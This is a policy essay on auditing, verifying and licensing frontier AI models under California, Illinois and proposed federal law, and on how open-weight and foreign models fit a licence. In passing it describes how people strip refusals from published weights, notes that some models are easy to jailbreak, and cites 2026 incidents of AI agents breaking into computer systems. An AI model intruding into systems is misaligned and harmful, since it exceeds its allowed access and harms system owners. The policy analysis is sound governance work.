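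A companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditing more broadly. From 2029, only auditors on a public registry may sell audits of the controls that state law requires for AI systems, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the registry. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient.

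The two laws give developers little incentive to volunteer for an audit. An audit no longer shields a developer from liability, and a report showing that the developer ignored a warning could be used against it in court. Customers or insurers might still ask for an audit. The laws may matter more as preparation for later rules, and MLex (2026) calls them the first step towards future auditing requirements.

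### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, goes further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create a national system with two levels of checking, both for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only inside the company. A developer that had spent $9 billion could avoid this stricter check even if its model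 were as dangerous as a very large developer's. The June draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office would have required every large developer to hire a licensed verifier.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't soften the findings before officials see them. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough. The bill doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, but it requires the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

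The standard is permissive, since safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that brings $200 billion a year in benefits and has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected loss is $100 billion a year. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if they received few of the benefits. A private verifier would decide how much danger the public should accept, a decision the British business committee wanted to leave to an accountable government.

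If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm need not be close. The virus model from the earlier example might therefore qualify if a court accepted that a 0.3 percent yearly chance of an attack was material.

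Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The lack of these additional powers is the bill's most important omission. A verifier could report every six months that a developer's biological safeguards were inadequate, yet the developer might face only embarrassment until the danger became imminent.

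| Design | Must developers use a verifier? | Protection from lawsuits | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | Not the inducement to join | The licensed regulator, through its rules |
| Private governance | No | For certified developers, against misuse claims | None; the developer loses its protection |
| California's SB 813 | No | None; an audit is only evidence | None |
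| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, if "very large" | For verifiers, but not developers | The commerce secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |

The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in third-party auditing, transparency and incident reporting, and its sponsors name the Illinois law as a target in their summary. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill, and on 19 November she released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and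 she may proceed without him.

Without the full text of the rewrite, it is hard to say what would happen to the Illinois audits. A court would have to decide whether a state's yearly audit was stronger or weaker than more frequent federal checks of fewer companies.

### When the developer picks its checker

Suppose two of five verifiers would pass a model that the other three would fail. A developer that knows this will hire one of the two and pass every time. If an agency assigned the verifier at random, the model would pass 40 percent of the time. But if the developer could ask for a different verifier after each failure, it would have a 90 percent chance of passing within three attempts. Random assignment therefore works only if the first result stands or the developer has to fix the problem before trying again.

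Developers' choices also affect the verifiers, as the three strict ones lose business and may relax their standards or close. FRONTIER's ban on paying annual auditors according to their results doesn't prevent this, because a developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire another auditor next year. The bill leaves it to the department to set conflict-of-interest and funding rules for licensed verifiers.

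The best evidence on remedies comes from a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

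The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which remedy mattered most. Each probably needs the others. For example, a fixed fee removes an auditor's reason to please the client but also lets a lazy auditor do as little as possible, which repeated measurements catch. A model's ability to help with a pathogen is also much harder to measure twice than smoke from a chimney.

Congress could copy most of this for AI. Developers would pay a levy to the agency, which would assign verifiers for fixed terms and pay them. FRONTIER already lets the department order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings. The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified verifiers. If only two organisations can assess biological risks properly, choosing between them at random offers little variety, and choosing at random from all verifiers may assign the work to cybersecurity experts. The bill's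 subcontracting rules could help, since a verifier may hire specialists but remains responsible for their work.

Anthropic has suggested rating evaluators, but ratings based on catastrophes would take decades to become informative. The agency could instead test verifiers by planting flaws for them to find. For example, a developer could secretly switch off a biological filter on a test version of its model, under the agency's supervision, and the agency could record which verifiers noticed. If it published the results, customers and courts would know how much weight to give each verifier's approval.

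Revoking a verifier's licence is the most severe remedy, and it is easy to design badly. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled regulatory markets with evolutionary game theory. They warn against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies will adapt to how closely the regulators look, which discourages regulators from inventing better tests. They recommend paying regulators unless the regulators miss a danger they should have found.

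The FRONTIER bill comes close to this by protecting verifiers that report problems. A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The threat to revoke a verifier's licence may not be credible, though. After Enron collapsed in 2001, a criminal case destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and left four large accounting firms to audit most big American companies. The government has since had good reason to avoid losing another. With only three or four AI verifiers, revoking one licence could leave several developers without a verifier. Short suspensions and fines would be easier to use.

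FRONTIER would also make licensed verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be liable. The immunity is understandable, since a small nonprofit could not pay the damages from a pandemic and might refuse the work if it were liable for them. But it removes one reason for verifiers to be careful, which makes the rechecks and the threat of losing the licence more important.

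### How much a verifier needs to see

An independent verifier can still be wrong if the developer gives it too little information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

- **Level 1** is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The auditor sees some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company says.
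- **Level 2** gives the auditor more time and access, and extends to how the organisation manages risk.
- **Level 3** requires enough access and independent checking that the auditor depends much less on the company's honesty.
- **Level 4** is continuous verification meant to detect even determined deception by the company.

They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The two higher levels need methods that do not yet exist in usable form.

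The 2026 cases show what each level would add. The review of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach lasted six days on site and did not cover OpenAI's own conduct, so it resembles the first level. METR's embedded team at Anthropic is closer to the second. An auditor at the second level could probably have seen the company-wide records that would have revealed that Anthropic's contractor traffic lacked biological filters. If Anthropic had falsified those records, which nobody suggests, the auditor would have needed the third level or higher to detect it.

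FRONTIER would entitle a verifier to access staff, systems and unredacted records, as far as its assessment reasonably requires. That access is enough for the second level and perhaps some of the third. But the bill doesn't set the level of confidence a verifier must reach before calling safeguards adequate. Every certificate should state its level, because a judge or customer might otherwise treat a two-week audit as proof of safety.

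### Liability and insurance instead of approval

Liability doesn't require licensed verifiers or approval before release, and it lets developers find the cheapest effective precautions. It fails when the potential damage is more than a company can pay, because the company may then take far fewer precautions than the risk warrants.

Suppose a developer has assets of $300 billion and a precaution would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society but only $300 million to the developer, which cannot lose more than it owns. If the precaution costs $1 billion, the developer will skip it, even if the law makes the developer liable for all the damage.

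Compulsory insurance would give another party a financial stake in safety. Boiler insurers began inspecting boilers in the nineteenth century because explosions cost them money, and an AI insurer would have a similar reason to hire strict verifiers. But an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond the policy's limit. One offering $1 billion of cover would bear 0.01 percent of a $10 trillion loss. Insurers also base their prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes so far.

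In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil suggests a way around the limit. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If such an accident were 100 times as likely as the $10 trillion catastrophe, charging the developer an extra $100 billion for each one would make it bear the catastrophe's full expected cost while it could still pay.

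Courts would struggle to estimate these figures, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times compensatory damages, though a legislature might be able to authorise more. The idea suits AI agents that break into computer systems, because the 2026 breaches were the kind of smaller accident it requires. It suits bioweapons much less well, since the first successful attack might already be catastrophic.

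For harms that would bankrupt the developer, a verifier's approval would therefore have to be a condition of release. Developers should stay liable for ordinary harms even with that approval. California's rule that an audit is evidence, but not a defence in itself, seems the right way to treat a verifier's approval.

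## Open-weight and foreign models under a national licence

Requiring approval before release matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can correct a mistaken approval afterwards. A licence would otherwise rely on monitoring use and being able to recall the model. Once the weights are public, other people can run the model on their own computers and leave out the classifiers, and the developer can no longer monitor use. Nobody can recall the model either, because that would mean finding and deleting every copy.

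The only remaining safeguard is the refusals trained into the weights, which users can easily remove. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point to thousands of models on Hugging Face whose guardrails people have deliberately removed. Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 after extra safety tests.

A developer can lose some control even without publishing the weights. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, a policy head at OpenAI, told the House of Commons business committee that the company could halt a dangerous model it controlled, but that it does not always have control when somebody else hosts the model. A licence could require every commercial host to switch the model off on request, but if the weights were published,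 the authority would not know who the hosts were.

In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed among ten gaps in British law. It notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, that these models are easy to adopt and hard to control, and that their low cost will probably speed their spread. It adds that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. The new regulator it wants could delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services, as the Society for Computers and Law explains. Suspension would stop a British company from hosting a published model, but downloaded copies would keep working, so the regulator would have to act before publication.

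### What an authority could require before publication

Examiners should test the version of a model that an attacker would make. Attackers can remove the safeguards from published weights, so only the result without safeguards should count for an open-weight model. If the law allows a model to at most double a novice's chance of succeeding at a harmful task, and a model with its safeguards off triples it, the authority might license the developer to host the model behind classifiers but not to publish its weights.

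OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because a test version it had deliberately made dangerous was not substantially more dangerous than other available models. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard changes as other models do, and that no outsider oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

If an authority allows each new model to be 10 percent more dangerous than the last, the ninth model can be more than twice as dangerous as the first. Still, refusing to license a model achieves little if people can already download one just as dangerous. An authority could therefore accept comparison with available models as grounds for licensing a model that adds no danger, and hold every other model to a fixed limit.

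Developers can also try to build safeguards into the weights, by removing dangerous knowledge from a model or designing it to resist retraining. Researchers have criticised these methods for damaging useful abilities or being easy to defeat, though Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss them. The authority should give credit for such a safeguard only if it survives a serious attempt to remove it, made with a stated budget for computing and staff.

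Publication can also come last in a series of steps. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects the choice between open and closed models and proposes tiers of release tied to safety. Under a licence, the developer might host the model for six months, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if neither step had revealed a serious danger. Hosting the model first would expose it to real attempts at misuse, which examiners cannot fully anticipate. The authority would still need a wide safety margin, because people will keep improving a published model with new tools and training, and the authority cannot withdraw the licence when they succeed.

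Legislators could avoid these difficulties by exempting open-weight models, but that would leave the least controllable releases outside the licence. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. His logic is right, but regulators who apply the same rule to all models will still refuse more open releases than hosted ones, because they cannot count monitoring as a safeguard for an open model.

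### Reaching developers abroad

Hassabis would apply his standards body's tests to frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit their models. When the US government lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute said it was still unclear how officials would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker guardrails in the American market (TechCentral, *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*).

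The most obvious way for the United States to influence foreign developers would be to forbid them to sell Americans the use of an unlicensed frontier model. That would matter to a company hoping for American revenue, and it would stop foreign rivals from undercutting licensed developers by skipping the tests. It would have much less effect on a developer that gives its weights away, and none on an attacker who downloads them in another country.

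The government could also regulate hosting. Any company with servers can offer a published model to customers, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the possible hosts. A law could require hosts to offer only licensed models, which would cover most ordinary business use.

A national licensing law would not cover a group that runs an open-weight model itself. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model requires a server that may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the law would hinder a lone amateur more than a well-funded group. But the amateur could rent chips by the hour from a cloud provider, which normally doesn't know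 which model a customer runs. Cloud providers could check their customers' identities, as the 2024 Senate framework proposed, but providers in other countries might not.

Controls on chips work earlier, by making a dangerous model harder to train. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. The controls don't affect models that already exist, and Chinese developers can use domestic chips, smuggled ones or data centres abroad. OpenAI reportedly supports a new bipartisan effort in Congress to tighten the controls (Tom's Hardware, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Washington could instead offer chips to developers that submit to testing, but this would help them train their next model.

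Together, these measures could protect fair competition in America and make misuse harder, but they could not stop a capable attacker from obtaining a published foreign model.

### What a few months are worth

How much unlicensed models matter to a national licence depends on how soon they catch up with licensed ones. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. In September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, estimated a gap of just over four months, Tom's Hardware reports.

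The gap can be shorter for a particular skill. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a day it had displaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable only five weeks earlier. That leaderboard covers the design of web pages and similar work, so a high rank on it is little evidence of what a model can do with pathogens. All these figures exclude models that the leading companies have built but not released.

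Suppose a new model would create a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a deadly biological attack if anyone could use it without safeguards, and a licence removes that risk entirely for the licensed model. (These figures are invented.) If an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later, the total chance of an attack over three years is about 0.9 percent without the licence and 0.8 percent with it. The licence only delays the risk by four months, which lowers the total by 0.1 percentage points.

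Suppose the public can build defences that halve the risk, and that this takes four months. If work starts when the licensed model comes out, the defences are ready just as the open-weight model arrives, and the total risk falls to 0.4 percent. Without a licence, the same work would bring it to 0.5 percent, because the public would be exposed until the defences were ready. So if people would have built the defences anyway, the licence still reduces the risk by only 0.1 points. But if nobody would have started without the examiners' warning, the risk without a licence would be 0.9 percent, and the licence reduces it by 0.5 points.

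A licensing authority should therefore have a duty to warn the organisations that can prepare, such as software companies, hospitals and vaccine makers. A confidential report that goes only to the developer would waste most of the time gained.

A four-month delay also helps more against some dangers than others. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it, although the British committee notes that finding flaws protects key services only if somebody can identify the affected systems and deploy the fixes. Biological defences take longer to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was extraordinarily fast. In four months, a government could perhaps tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but it could not prepare for every pathogen a model might help someone make.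 A licence alone therefore delays biological dangers without giving defenders enough time to remove them.

### The case for openness

Defenders of open weights rightly say that publication lets independent researchers study a model and try to break it. Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's biology tests on a version of Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards, but they could if the weights were public. For dangerous models, an authority could get much of the same benefit by requiring developers to give vetted researchers access to the weights, with a right to publish criticism. This approach would lose the contributions of people nobody thought to vet, which is a good reason to leave most models outside the restriction.

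Openness also helps competition. The Manhattan Institute explains that when several companies host the same weights, they push prices towards the cost of computing. Customers can adapt the model, run it on their own hardware, and keep it if the developer raises prices or closes. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many fears about safety are genuine, but suspects that commercial interests also influence the leading American companies' warnings, since cheaper open models threaten their business. An authority can reduce this suspicion by setting a fixed danger threshold and licensing any open-weight model below it, however much business the model takes from OpenAI or Anthropic.

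The Manhattan Institute would go further and require developers that receive antitrust protection for cooperating on security to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after an independent risk evaluation. This would give businesses an American alternative to Chinese models without requiring developers to publish their newest and most powerful models. But a fixed schedule would put pressure on the evaluators, because a developer whose model failed could lose its antitrust protection. Developers should be allowed to miss a release for this reason without losing that protection.

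Some supporters also think openness makes everyone safer. According to TechCentral, Zhipu founder Tang Jie argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. His argument has some merit in cybersecurity. A hospital could use an open model to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company, and attackers will look for those flaws in any case. Giving defenders a model some weeks before everyone else would keep this benefit while helping attackers less.

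The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but nobody can protect millions of people from a new virus that quickly. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and most potential victims have no use for a model's expertise in pathogens. A licence could reasonably let developers publish a model with strong hacking skills sooner than one with equally strong biological skills.

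### Whether licensing hands the lead to China

Opponents of licensing argue that it would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, giving China more customers and perhaps a military advantage. Some evidence supports the claim about customers. The Manhattan Institute describes Chinese models as already the global default for open-weight AI, and reports that independent tests found them far easier to jailbreak than American ones. A strict licence that drove users to those models could make the world less safe, even if every licensed model were excellent.

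The size of the effect depends on the delay. If a review takes six weeks and American developers lead by four months, or about 17 weeks, their lead in released models falls to about 11 weeks. Developers can train the next model while examiners test the last, so the lead does not fall by another six weeks with each new model. Chinese developers may also learn partly from the answers of released American models, in which case delaying those releases would slow them down too. The conditions on weight security would help protect the lead, since a rival that steals the weights catches up immediately.

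The objection is much more serious if a model fails its review and stays off the market for a year. A tiered licence would limit the damage by letting government departments and vetted companies use the model in the meantime, so the armed forces at least would not fall behind. The model's developer would still lose revenue that could have paid for research. Congress would have to decide whether preventing a particular danger was worth that loss. It could keep such cases rare by making the licence cover only a few catastrophic risks.

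The argument also assumes that China will keep publishing its best models without restriction. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and some observers took this as a final decision. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's speech also called for risk awareness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. China's rules on generative AI likewise give equal emphasis to development and security. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

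DeepSeek has already set some limits for itself in a three-level policy it published in December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*).

| Model's ability | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the best open-weight model | No special conditions |
| At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the global frontier | A check against its safety red lines, strict safeguards, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; it also considers a staged release |
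| At or above the global frontier | A check against the red lines, and proof of an adequate safety margin, recorded internally |

If DeepSeek keeps to this policy, it may hold back the weights of its most capable models, and the gap between open and closed models could widen. The policy has the usual weaknesses of a company safety framework, since DeepSeek sets the red lines and judges its own evidence. DeepSeek also assesses its models against competitors' models rather than against a fixed level of danger, so if Moonshot published a model that could help make a pathogen, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one under the policy's lowest level.

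Only an agreement with Beijing could cover what market access, hosting rules and chip controls miss. The British committee wants high-risk releases on the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, though it warns that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home. An agreement not to publish weights above a certain biological threshold would be easier to check than most arms control agreements, because either government could download a suspicious model and test it. A published model could not be recalled, but each side would know whether the other was complying before deciding what to publish next.
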